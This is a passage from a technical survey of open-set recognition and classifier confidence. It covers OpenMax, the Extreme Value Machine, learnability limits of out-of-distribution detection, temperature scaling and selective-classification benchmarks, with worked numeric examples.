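A better distribution wouldn't help with lookalikes. The test treats the top score as a match if it is an outlier among the non-match scores, but a wrong person's score can be an outlier too. If employee 640's twin brother comes to the door, 640's photograph might score 0.75 while the rest of the tail has a scale of 0.40. The score exceeds the limit of 0.72, so the test declares a wrong answer correct. Poor light can cause the opposite error by lowering a true match's score until it is no longer an outlier.

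Biometrics researchers have long known that such errors involve some people more often than others. They call people whom others easily match "lambs" and people who easily match others "wolves". Sgroi and colleagues classified pairs instead, calling a pair of different people "weak" if its score was closer to both people's most match-like non-match scores than to their least match-like ones. Using the combined scores of three algorithms, they classified about 2.3% of pairs from different sessions (1.9 million of 83 million) as weak.

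They then measured what share of true pairs the system could accept while accepting one false pair in a thousand. The rate was 92.5% when the false pairs were the easiest ones and 46.1% when they were the weak ones. Some drop was inevitable, since they had chosen the weak pairs for their match-like scores, but its size shows how much an average over all non-matches can hide. In their examples, gender, age and ethnicity did not individually explain which pairs were weak.

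The extreme value test is more likely to miss an error caused by one lookalike than an error caused by twenty. Twenty lookalikes would fill the tail, raise the fitted distribution and make the test more cautious. A single lookalike's score stands out exactly as a true match's would, so the scores from that comparison contain no sign of the error. A second photograph may not help either, because the person will resemble the same lookalike in that one too.

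### Faces and neural networks

Later researchers applied extreme value theory to the features that neural networks compute from faces. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017), the gallery held 602 people. The probes also included 4,096 people the system had never seen, and some of 1,070 people it had seen in training but who were not in the gallery, like airport staff who pass a watch-list camera every day.

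Günther and colleagues compared three ways to score a probe. The first measured the similarity between its features and those in the gallery. The second transformed the features beforehand to separate the people seen in training. The third used the Extreme Value Machine, a classifier that fits Weibull distributions around each gallery photograph instead of around each probe. When every probe showed somebody in the gallery, the three did almost equally well, and the best ranked the right person first for 96% of probes.

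The differences appeared when the system also had to reject people. Plain similarity was poor at rejecting both groups of outsiders. The transformed features rejected the familiar outsiders very well but not the strangers, while the extreme value method rejected both about equally well. Günther and colleagues counted an identification as successful only if the right person came first and scored above the threshold, so the result covers correct identification as well as the rejection of unfamiliar faces.

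Tail size again mattered. Sizes from 75 to 1,500 made little difference to naming people in the gallery, but both small and large tails made the rejection of outsiders worse, and 500 was best overall. Günther and colleagues chose 500 using a set that contained all their test photographs, and one of them, Terrance Boult, had also worked on the 2011 method, so their results are not an independent test of it. With good features, the extreme value approach added almost nothing to the choice among known people, so it seems most useful for recognising that a visitor is not in the gallery. Bendale (2016) pursued the same aim for general image classifiers with a method called OpenMax.

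## Experiments with classes the system never saw

Suppose a neural network classifies pictures as hammerhead sharks, great white sharks or baseballs. If someone gives it a picture of a rock, all three labels are wrong, and a perfect correctness predictor would mark the network's answer as wrong. This is partly an easy task, because the predictor only has to detect that the picture is unlike the training data and doesn't have to tell the sharks apart. But the training data contain no rocks, and the next unknown picture may show something else.

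### Why the probabilities look normal

A typical network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores v₁ to v_N into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_N))

The probabilities always sum to one, with nothing left over for "none of these". Evidence against baseballs and great whites therefore raises the probability of a hammerhead, even if the picture doesn't look much like one.

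Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores, not on their overall level. Suppose a photograph of a hammerhead scores 10 for hammerhead, 8 for great white and 5 for baseball, while a photograph of an unfamiliar fish scores 6, 4 and 1. Every score is four points lower for the unfamiliar fish, but both sets of scores give probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, so no threshold on them can separate the two photographs.

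Bendale and Boult (2015) report in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities. They also point to computer-generated "fooling" images from other researchers. Networks assign these images to a class with near certainty, even though people see no recognisable object in them.

### Open-space risk

In 2013 Scheirer and other colleagues proposed a measure of how much a classifier claims to recognise beyond its training data. Open space is the region far from any training example of a class. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, give the definition as

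open-space risk = (volume of open space labelled as the class) / (total volume labelled as the class)

where the total is taken over a ball that contains both the training examples and the open space. Suppose all the training examples of a class lie between 0 and 1 on a scale that ends at 10. A classifier that gives the class label to everything above 0 has an open-space risk of 0.9. If it stopped at 1.25, the risk would be 0.2.

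Bendale and Boult note that the definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in which space. They measure it between the scores inside the network, because distance between pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. Another limitation is that open-space risk measures the volume of a region and ignores how often inputs occur in it. If most unknown inputs fall just beside the training data, a classifier can have a low open-space risk and still accept nearly all of them.

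### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax replaces softmax in a trained network and adds a probability for "unknown". It adapts the Weibull test on match scores, but fits the distribution to distances within each class. The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly:

1. Record the list of class scores for each image, called its activation vector.
2. Average these vectors within each class to get the class's mean activation vector.
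3. Measure how far each image's vector is from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.

For a new input, OpenMax revises the scores of the α highest-scoring classes. If the class ranked i has score v, and the input is at distance d from that class's mean, the amount it removes is

v × ((α − i)/α) × F(d)

where F is the class's fitted cumulative distribution. An input further away than almost all the correct training images has an F(d) close to 1 and loses the most. The rank factor makes the reduction smaller for lower-ranked classes, because Bendale and Boult expected the distances to be informative only for the top few. OpenMax adds up everything it has removed, makes the total the score of the "unknown" class, and applies softmax to all N + 1 scores. It rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed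 in the paper's algorithm has exp(−(d/λ)ᵏ) in place of F(d), which would let distant inputs keep their scores. The accompanying text describes the cumulative distribution.)

The earlier example of the hammerhead and the unfamiliar fish can be continued with α = 3, mean vectors of (10, 7, 4) for hammerheads and (7, 10, 4) for great whites, and a shape and scale of 4 for both Weibull fits. The hammerhead photograph is 1.41 from the hammerhead mean, which gives F = 0.016. The fish is 5.83 from the same mean, which gives F = 0.989. The fish therefore loses 6 × 2/3 × 0.989 = 3.96 points from its hammerhead score and 1.33 points from its great white score, so "unknown" receives the total of 5.29.

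| | Hammerhead | Great white | Baseball | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead photograph: original scores | 10 | 8 | 5 | none |
| Revised scores | 9.90 | 6.57 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| Revised probabilities | 95.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Unfamiliar fish: original scores | 6 | 4 | 1 | none |
| Revised scores | 2.04 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 5.29 |
| Revised probabilities | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 88.9% |

OpenMax rejects the fish and becomes more confident about the hammerhead, because the photograph is fairly far from the great white mean.

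An unknown species of shark is harder to reject. If it scores 9, 8 and 4, it is 1.41 from the hammerhead mean, the same distance as the real hammerhead, and OpenMax calls it a hammerhead with a probability of 81%. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their method will probably accept unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, so they kept the threshold on the winning probability.

They also prove that thresholding the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk, with distance measured between activation vectors. Open-space risk measures only volume, so the proof does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct or bound the error rate.

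### How OpenMax performed

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier that is right on about 57.1% of pictures from its 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set had 50,000 pictures of those classes, 15,000 pictures from about 360 categories that an earlier edition of ImageNet had included, and 15,000 fooling images. They fitted each Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances and revised the scores of the top ten classes.

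OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more correctly than the network alone, which can't reject anything, a gain of 12.3 points. If the network had its usual accuracy on the known classes, it got about 28,600 images right and OpenMax got about 38,400, or 48% of the total. OpenMax still got more than half of the images wrong, either by naming the wrong class or by making the wrong decision about whether to reject.

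Half of the images that OpenMax should have rejected were fooling images, and it did especially well on those. A fooling image gets a high score for one class but lacks the pattern of scores for related classes that a real picture produces (a photo of a hammerhead also gets fairly high scores for other sharks). A door camera will rarely capture such images unless somebody makes them on purpose, so the average gain probably overstates how much OpenMax would help it reject ordinary strangers.

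OpenMax also rejected some pictures of known classes that the network had misclassified, often because they contained several objects. One picture had the official label "agama", a kind of lizard, but the network's best guess was "jeep". OpenMax rejected the whole picture, but when Bendale and Boult cropped out the two objects, it accepted one crop as a jeep and the other as an agama. These cases are the closest their experiments come to testing the prediction of correctness in general, but Bendale and Boult give only examples and no error rate.

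### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax measures how far members of a class are from their average. The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) instead uses the distance to other classes and fits a separate distribution around each training point.

For a training point, the EVM finds the nearest points of other classes and halves each distance. If only one other point existed, a boundary midway between the two would be the natural choice, so each half-distance is an estimate of where the class ends. The EVM fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest of these estimates. The probability that a new input at distance d still belongs with the training point is then

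Ψ(d) = exp(−(d/λ)ᵏ)

Suppose the nearest points of other classes are between 4 and 5 units from a training point, and the fit gives a scale of 2.3 and a shape of 8. An input 1 unit away gets a probability of 0.999, an input 2.3 units away gets 0.37, and an input 3 units away gets 0.0002. The EVM gives each class the highest probability the input gets from any of that class's training points. It then answers with the class that has the highest probability, or "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold.

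The EVM saves memory by dropping training points that others of the same class already cover. With 50 ImageNet classes, it kept 16,309 of 64,817 points, about a quarter.

The method sets a class's boundary closer in when other known classes are nearby and farther out when they are not. If the nearest known class were 10 units away, the boundary would lie about 5 units out, and an unknown class 3 units away would be accepted. Unknown classes won't necessarily be as far away as the known ones.

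Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on descriptions of printed letters. They chose 15 letters at random as known, added up to 11 unknown ones, and repeated this 20 times. The best earlier method, W-SVM, did slightly better than the EVM but stored many more points. On ImageNet, they started with 50 known classes, added 50 more at a time up to 200, and tested each stage with up to 200 unknown classes. The EVM did much better than an earlier method that compares each input with class averages. Its accuracy rose as they added classes, which they attributed to how well it rejected unknown inputs. With 50 known and 200 unknown classes of equal size, rejecting every input would give 80% accuracy, but the EVM also had a higher F1 score than the earlier method.

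The theory again gave no rule for how many distances to include in the fit. The best number was 75 for the letters, about 0.5% of the training data, but 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of its training data and far too much to count as an extreme tail. Rudd and colleagues argue that ImageNet's 4,096 features create many more directions in which a class can have a boundary, and that the number of distances per feature and class is about 0.17 for both data sets. But this match depends on counting all 26 letters, and the figure for letters would be 0.31 if only the 15 known in each test were counted. As with match scores, the Weibull formula may work well for reasons other than the theorem.

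### Better classifiers reject better

Researchers usually compared such methods with one simple baseline, thresholding the highest softmax probability. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of the reported progress came from better methods and how much from better-trained networks. They measured open-set performance with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen picture of a known class gets higher confidence than one of an unknown class. This ranking measure does not account for whether the network classified the known pictures correctly.

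In one study, researchers trained three methods on small collections of images with some classes held out. On CIFAR10, for example, the networks were trained on six classes, and the other four appeared only in the test. Across methods and data sets, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and open-set AUROC was 0.95.

They then improved the baseline with longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques for raising accuracy. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest raw score, the maximum logit. Unknown images tend to produce weaker signals, and softmax hides this difference. In the example above, the maximum logit is 10 for the hammerhead and 6 for the unfamiliar fish, so it separates the two without a Weibull fit.

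| Test | Baseline as first reported | Improved baseline | ARPL + CS, a leading specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.6 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | 67.7 | 93.6 | 91.0 |
| TinyImageNet (20 known classes, 180 unknown) | 57.7 | 83.0 | 78.2 |

Over six tests, the baseline's AUROC rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the training improvements, since the improved network already reached 82.7% on TinyImageNet with ordinary softmax probabilities. When Vaze and colleagues applied the same improvements to ARPL + CS, its average differed from the baseline's by only 0.03 points.

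They also tested standard networks on ImageNet, with two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The "easy" classes were far from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories, and the "hard" ones were close. The correlation was 0.63 for easy classes and 0.88 for hard ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

This is good evidence that much of the earlier progress on unknown classes was progress in classification. It also shows that judging can take little extra computation, since the baseline ranks inputs with a number the classifier already computes. But the two tasks can improve together without being equally hard. On ImageNet, the improved baseline correctly classified 78.8% of pictures from known classes and had an AUROC of 78.7 for easy unknown classes and 72.8 for hard ones. These similar numbers are on different scales, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 but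 an accuracy of only 0.1%.

### How far the link goes

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would give perfectly calibrated probabilities, so they suspect that more accurate networks are better calibrated and therefore less confident about unfamiliar pictures. The step from better calibration to lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures is weak, because a network could be perfectly calibrated on pictures of known classes and still label every rock a baseball with 99% confidence.

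Other results show that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how well they detect unknown classes. *Recursive Counterfactual Deconfounding for Object Recognition* (2023) compares methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Two methods had 91.7% accuracy on the known species, but on the unknown species most similar to these, one had an AUROC of 0.674 and the other 0.776. A third method had only 73.5% accuracy on the known species and an AUROC of 0.780 on the same unknown species. Across the eight methods listed for a convolutional network, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC works out to about 0.5 for the easiest unknown species and 0.1 for the hardest. Eight methods is a small sample, but their training varies much more than in a comparison within one family of networks. Accuracy seems to predict open-set performance well among similar networks and poorly among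 networks trained in different ways.

Longer training and more varied images improve accuracy, but they also change the features a network computes, and the changed features might help with unknown classes directly. The experiments show that the same training recipe improved both accuracy and performance on unknown classes, which is what someone choosing a system needs to know, but they don't show that the first improvement caused the second.

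Part of the disagreement is about the measure. Many researchers now report the open-set classification rate (OSCR). *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which extends open-set tests to recognising actions in video from a few examples, also reports it. OSCR is the area under a curve that plots, across confidence thresholds, the share of all known inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. It can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, so some correlation between the two is built in. In the ImageNet tests of Vaze and colleagues, the specialised method ARPL had a slightly higher AUROC than the maximum logit but a lower OSCR, because its classifier was less accurate.

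OSCR measures correctness more closely than AUROC between known and unknown pictures does. But if the network mistakes a great white for a hammerhead, OSCR is the same whether the system abstains or gives the wrong name. The difference matters to a user who acts on the answers. Benchmarks that mix misclassified and unknown inputs count wrong answers on both known and unknown classes.

### When detection is impossible to learn

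Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from any of the known classes. Ordinary classification of known inputs has a well-developed theory of how many examples are enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when such a theory also exists for out-of-distribution detection in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper.

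In their model, the learner receives n labelled examples of known classes and none of unknown ones. At test time it meets a mixture of both, in unknown proportions. It must name the known inputs and put the unknown ones in a single extra class. Detection is learnable if one algorithm satisfies

expected risk after n examples − lowest risk available ≤ ε(n)

for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration, with the same ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows. Risk here is the average penalty for errors. They also define a version for rankings, with AUROC in place of risk.

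The theory rules out learning when known and unknown inputs can look the same. Suppose one in ten photographs comes out completely black, whether it shows an employee or a stranger. To minimise errors about who is an employee, the system should accept black pictures if 1% of visitors are strangers and reject them if 99% are. Photographs of employees carry no information about how many strangers will come, so no learner trained only on them can do nearly as well as possible in both cases.

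Asking only for a ranking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose some employees' pictures are black and others are overexposed and white. Black pictures should rank lowest if all strangers' pictures are black, and white pictures should rank lowest if they are all white, but the learner can't determine in advance which ranking it will need.

Detection can be impossible even when the known and unknown classes don't overlap. Suppose known inputs occur everywhere on a scale from 0 to 1 except in one narrow gap, and the unknown class lies inside that gap. However many examples the learner has, the gap can be so narrow that the learner will almost certainly be unable to detect it from them. A learner that accepts everything between its examples will also accept the unknown class, while one that accepts only a tiny region around each example will reject most known inputs. Certificates for intervals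 failed for a similar reason.

For ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension ensures that some number of examples is enough. Fang and colleagues prove that it doesn't ensure this for detection without overlap, for either verdicts or rankings, except in special cases such as a small enough set of possible inputs. In the 2022 paper, they conjectured that a finite VC dimension would suffice if some available rule separated known from unknown inputs perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with rules that accept every point from 0 to 1 except one. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, the same as thresholds. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share α of test inputs is unknown, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all data without overlap. When half the test inputs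 are unknown, this bound is 25%.

Judging whether an input is known can therefore be infinitely harder than classifying known inputs, as measured by sample complexity. This is because the learner never receives examples of the unknown class. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that the setting is otherwise broadly the same as ordinary two-class learning.

### Assumptions that make it possible

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In uniform learning, the number of examples depends only on the permitted error and the required confidence, so one can set it in advance. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always stops with a good enough rule, but the number of examples it needs also depends on the data.

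| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs don't overlap | impossible | impossible |
| They are at least a given distance apart | possible | possible if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | possible | possible if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex (two or more dimensions) | impossible | impossible |
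| As in the row above, and known inputs have a continuous distribution | possible | impossible, even with a size limit |

The second row has the simplest algorithm. If every unknown input is more than a distance τ from every known one, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unknown input, and the accepted regions will cover more of the known data as examples accumulate. Acceptance therefore guarantees that an input is known, but not that the classifier has labeled it correctly.

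Such a guarantee can require a great many examples. If known inputs evenly fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, the learner needs billions, because covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius τ. Image classifiers use hundreds or thousands of features, although real images occupy only a small part of the feature space.

The circle example shows why a convex region isn't enough. A learner could accept the convex hull of its examples, since every point in it must be known. But if nearly all known inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite number of examples touches the edge only at those examples, so it misses almost all the known data. A continuous distribution rules this out because it puts no probability on the edge.

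Fang and colleagues look for necessary and sufficient conditions. If there are only finitely many possible inputs and the known and unknown data do not overlap, detection with one known class is learnable exactly when the learner can choose from almost every possible rule. The number of possible digital photographs is finite but far too large for this result to be of practical use. If inputs are bounded and only finitely many distributions of known data are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule is nearly optimal for both the known data and every unknown distribution that might accompany them. The excess risk can then shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

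Detectors still work reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may satisfy helpful assumptions such as separation, and that benchmarks may contain average cases, while the impossibility proofs concern the worst case. Both explanations are plausible, but neither guarantees that a particular system will receive only helpful data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, avoids the impossibility by using the unlabelled test inputs, which the learners in those proofs don't receive.

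### What chosen unknown classes leave open

The result of an open-set test depends on which unknown classes are chosen. In the bird tests of Vaze and colleagues, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3 for unknown species that shared few visible features with known ones, but 79.3 for more similar species. The number of unknown classes mattered much less. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen classes lowered performance by about 0.6 points, while switching from easy to hard classes lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

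Some older tests may not measure recognition of new classes. In one, networks are trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and are then tested on bees, porcupines and babies. A detector could succeed by reacting to colour or texture, which wouldn't help it flag an unfamiliar kind of truck as new.

Training a network to reject some unknown classes doesn't ensure that it will reject others. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared several methods, including OpenMax and the EVM, on three sets of ImageNet classes. They divided the classes into known ones, "negative" ones that could be used in training as examples to reject, and unknown ones that appeared only in the test. One training method taught the network to spread its probability evenly over all known classes when shown a negative picture. This helped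 nearly all the detectors that they then applied to the network's outputs. But most of the methods worked well on negative classes and tended to do poorly on unknown ones, especially in the harder conditions. A company that tested its door camera only on the kinds of stranger it had trained on would therefore overestimate how well the camera handles other strangers.

It is also hard to be sure that a network has never seen a class. Vaze and colleagues found that one network, a vision transformer, departed from the general trend on ImageNet, but its earlier training had included categories from the "unknown" test sets. For the bird tests, they avoided networks already trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

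Even a perfect test result would leave considerable doubt. The harder bird test includes 991 pictures of 34 species from the most difficult group. If those species were a random sample of the ones the system will meet in use, and the detector worked on all 34, it could still fail on up to about 8% of species, at 95% confidence. More pictures of the same 34 species wouldn't reduce that figure. The species are not actually a random sample, so even 8% is optimistic.

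The proportion of unknown inputs also affects how often a detector's flags are right. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* uses equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unknown inputs and 10% of known ones. In a balanced test, 90% of its flags are right. If it is used at a door where one visitor in a hundred is a stranger, only about 8% are. AUROC is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how often the detector will flag an employee.

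Thresholds have the same weakness. Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to set theirs, but only to get the general scale right. They state that no experiment can optimise a threshold over all the unknown classes a system might be given. A company can measure its false alarms on its own employees because it has their photographs, but it can estimate the rate of missed strangers only by assuming who will come to the door.

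## Benchmarks of confidence taken from the classifier itself

A company can measure how often its classifier confuses two employees, because it has labelled pictures of both, but it has no pictures of the strangers who will appear next month. For confusions between known classes, the correctness predictor that needs the least extra computation is a confidence score that the classifier already produces. Most benchmarks of these scores measure how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and a few also measure calibration.

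### Scores computed from the logits

The usual benchmark is the maximum softmax probability, which is also the baseline in the tests on unknown classes. Chow's rule uses the same score but needs exact probabilities, so researchers have tried other ways of summarising the network's logits (its raw class scores). *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) compares many of them.

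The softmax margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The logit margin is the same difference between logits, so it ignores every class except the top two. The maximum logit uses only the winning class's score and ignores all its rivals. Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N)

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence.

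The table compares these scores for three photographs and three classes. The first and third photographs are the hammerhead and the unfamiliar fish from the earlier example.

| | Logits 10, 8, 5 | Logits 10, 7.4, 7.4 | Logits 6, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| Softmax margin | 0.757 | 0.806 | 0.757 |
| Logit margin | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 10 | 6 |
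| Entropy | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Maximum softmax probability and entropy rank the first photograph's answer as more reliable than the second's. Both margins give the opposite order, because the second photograph has two weak rivals instead of one strong one. Only the maximum logit separates the first photograph from the third. The logits don't show which order is best, so choosing a score requires labelled answers.

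### Ensembles and distances between features

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If there are three classes and three networks each give 90% to a different class, the average is about a third for each class, so the ensemble's confidence is low even though every network's was high. Monte Carlo dropout needs less training than an ensemble because it uses one network, which it runs many times with a different random part switched off each time. Both methods add information about disagreement between runs, but they need several runs per input.

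The disagreement may not be what helps. Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that ensembles may simply be better classifiers. Galil and colleagues tested dropout on 11 ImageNet networks, with 30 runs per picture, and used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the score. For every network, AUROC was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower than with the maximum softmax probability from a single ordinary run. Since they changed both the number of runs and the score, the entropy may account for part of the drop.

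A third group of scores is computed from the network's features, the several hundred numbers that a typical image classifier computes just before the logits. A nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's features are from those of the closest training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from a class average, adjusting for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. These scores can use information that the logits leave out, but a wrong answer can still get a confident score if the photograph's features are typical of the wrong class.

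### One classifier, three sets of confidences

Calibration and ranking came apart between the two stock-market models, and they can also do so within one classifier. Suppose a classifier that is right 90% of the time labels 500 sharp photographs, of which it gets 98% right, and 500 blurred ones, of which it gets 82% right. It could report its confidence in any of these ways:

| Confidence on sharp photographs | Confidence on blurred photographs | Calibration error | AUROC |
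|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The confidences in the first two rows are equally well calibrated on average, but only those in the second help a company decide when to abstain. If it answered only on the sharp photographs, its error rate would fall from 10% to 2%. The badly calibrated confidences in the third row would allow the same reduction, but an insurer couldn't use them to set a price.

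### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a popular way to correct a network's confidence after training. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers usually choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on held-out examples. Suppose a two-class network is right 90% of the time when the gap between its logits is 4. Its confidence in those answers is 98.2%. A temperature of 1.82 reduces the gap to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%.

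Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change the network's answers, because the largest logit is still the largest. With two classes, it doesn't change how the answers rank by probability either, since a larger gap between the logits gives a higher probability at any temperature. Rankings by maximum logit or logit margin stay the same with any number of classes, because every score is divided by the same number.

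In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage with the accuracy it would have under a perfect ranking. They attribute the gap to ambiguous inputs, a classifier too limited for the task, ranking errors, chance in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Calibration that preserves the order of the scores can't reduce the ranking errors. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

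Galil and colleagues found that on ImageNet, temperature scaling usually improved AUROC too, often considerably. It can change how answers rank because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Suppose that for one picture the top class has a probability of 0.60 and the other 999 share the rest equally. For another picture, the top class has 0.65 and one other class has 0.35, so the second answer ranks higher. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the first answer 0.9996 and the second 0.78, which reverses their order.

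This probably explains much of the disagreement. In Galil and colleagues' study, the networks whose AUROC rose after temperature scaling tended to have temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to lose some AUROC. A temperature chosen for calibration therefore isn't necessarily good for ranking, so Cattelan and Silva choose the temperature by measuring selective performance directly.

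### The study of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured how well maximum softmax probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones for each of 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. People who judge their own answers in psychological experiments typically score between 0.6 and 0.75, although on quite different tasks.

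Accuracy barely predicted which classifiers had a high AUROC. The rank correlation between the two was 0.03 across all 523 classifiers. Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but its sign varied. It was 0.84 for a group of 31 vision transformers and −0.70 for 15 networks of the EfficientNet-V2 family.

For 33 ResNets the correlation was −0.28, whereas Vaze and colleagues had found a correlation of at least 0.99 between accuracy and the detection of unknown classes within that family. The two studies used different sets of networks, but the contrast may also arise because a classifier's errors change as it improves, while the unknown classes stay the same. A better classifier no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to detect.

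One vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384, reached 99% accuracy when it answered only the 47% of pictures it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL didn't reach 95%, no matter what share of the pictures it answered. A smaller vision transformer, less accurate overall than EfficientNet-V2-XL, exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the pictures.

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in one training method. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, helped most. It almost always raised AUROC and usually improved calibration, even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures. Training first on a larger set of images slightly lowered AUROC overall.

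Galil and colleagues couldn't explain why some vision transformers did so well. Those networks didn't all use the same optimiser or method of varying the training images, and one successful group wasn't pretrained on a larger collection. The only thing they shared was a batch size (the number of images per training step) of 4,096, compared with 2,048 or fewer for the others. Galil and colleagues doubted that this was enough to explain the gap.

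### Repairing a poor ranking

The low correlation suggests that classifying and judging whether an answer is correct are separate abilities. But the ranking could also be poor because the maximum softmax probability loses necessary information that the logits contain. Cattelan and Silva tested this second explanation on 84 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them.

Their method subtracts the mean from all the logits, divides the results by their overall size, and uses the largest as the confidence:

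confidence = (largest logit − mean) / (Σ |logit − mean|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For the hammerhead's logits of 10, 8 and 5, with p = 2, this gives 0.66. Doubling all three logits would leave this score unchanged but raise the maximum softmax probability from 0.876 to 0.982. Large logits alone therefore no longer produce high confidence. The developer chooses p using labelled examples, and one example per class was enough for large gains.

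With this kind of adjustment, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. Without it, the network's error rate never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the network answered fewer pictures. ViT-L/16-384 reached 2% at 61.9% coverage, so the adjustment removed most of the difference between the two networks.

Cattelan and Silva report that after the repair, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective performance. Their main measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so this result doesn't mean that accurate classifiers rank better. More likely, the repaired classifiers differed so little in ranking that accuracy was the main remaining difference. Much of the variation in ranking among the 523 classifiers may therefore come from how confidence is computed from the logits. For these networks, good rankings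 needed only about a thousand labelled examples and very little computation.

### Ordinary errors under distribution shift

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare methods from different fields, which had rarely been tested against one another. It uses six collections of images, including wildlife photographs and biomedical images, and two kinds of network. The tests cover ordinary images, images with added noise or blur, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. The measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve.

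The table gives the results, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted (noise, blur and so on) | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
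| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |

The two methods from research on unknown classes did better than softmax on new classes and worse on everything else. This pattern held over most of the benchmark. No method consistently beat softmax across all the tests, including three that train a network to output its own confidence.

An ordinary error often involves a familiar-looking picture. Suppose a photograph has logits of 10 for hammerhead and 9.8 for great white, and negligible scores for other classes. It looks very much like a shark, so its maximum logit is high, but the two species score almost equally, so its maximum softmax probability is only 0.55. A dim photograph with logits of 6 and 1 has a lower maximum logit but a maximum softmax probability of 0.993. For ranking these two answers, the gap between the top two logits matters more than the size of the largest.

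Distance from the training images has a similar weakness. A photograph can be close to these images but also near the boundary between two classes. An unusual photograph of a hammerhead may be far from them and still be easy to classify.

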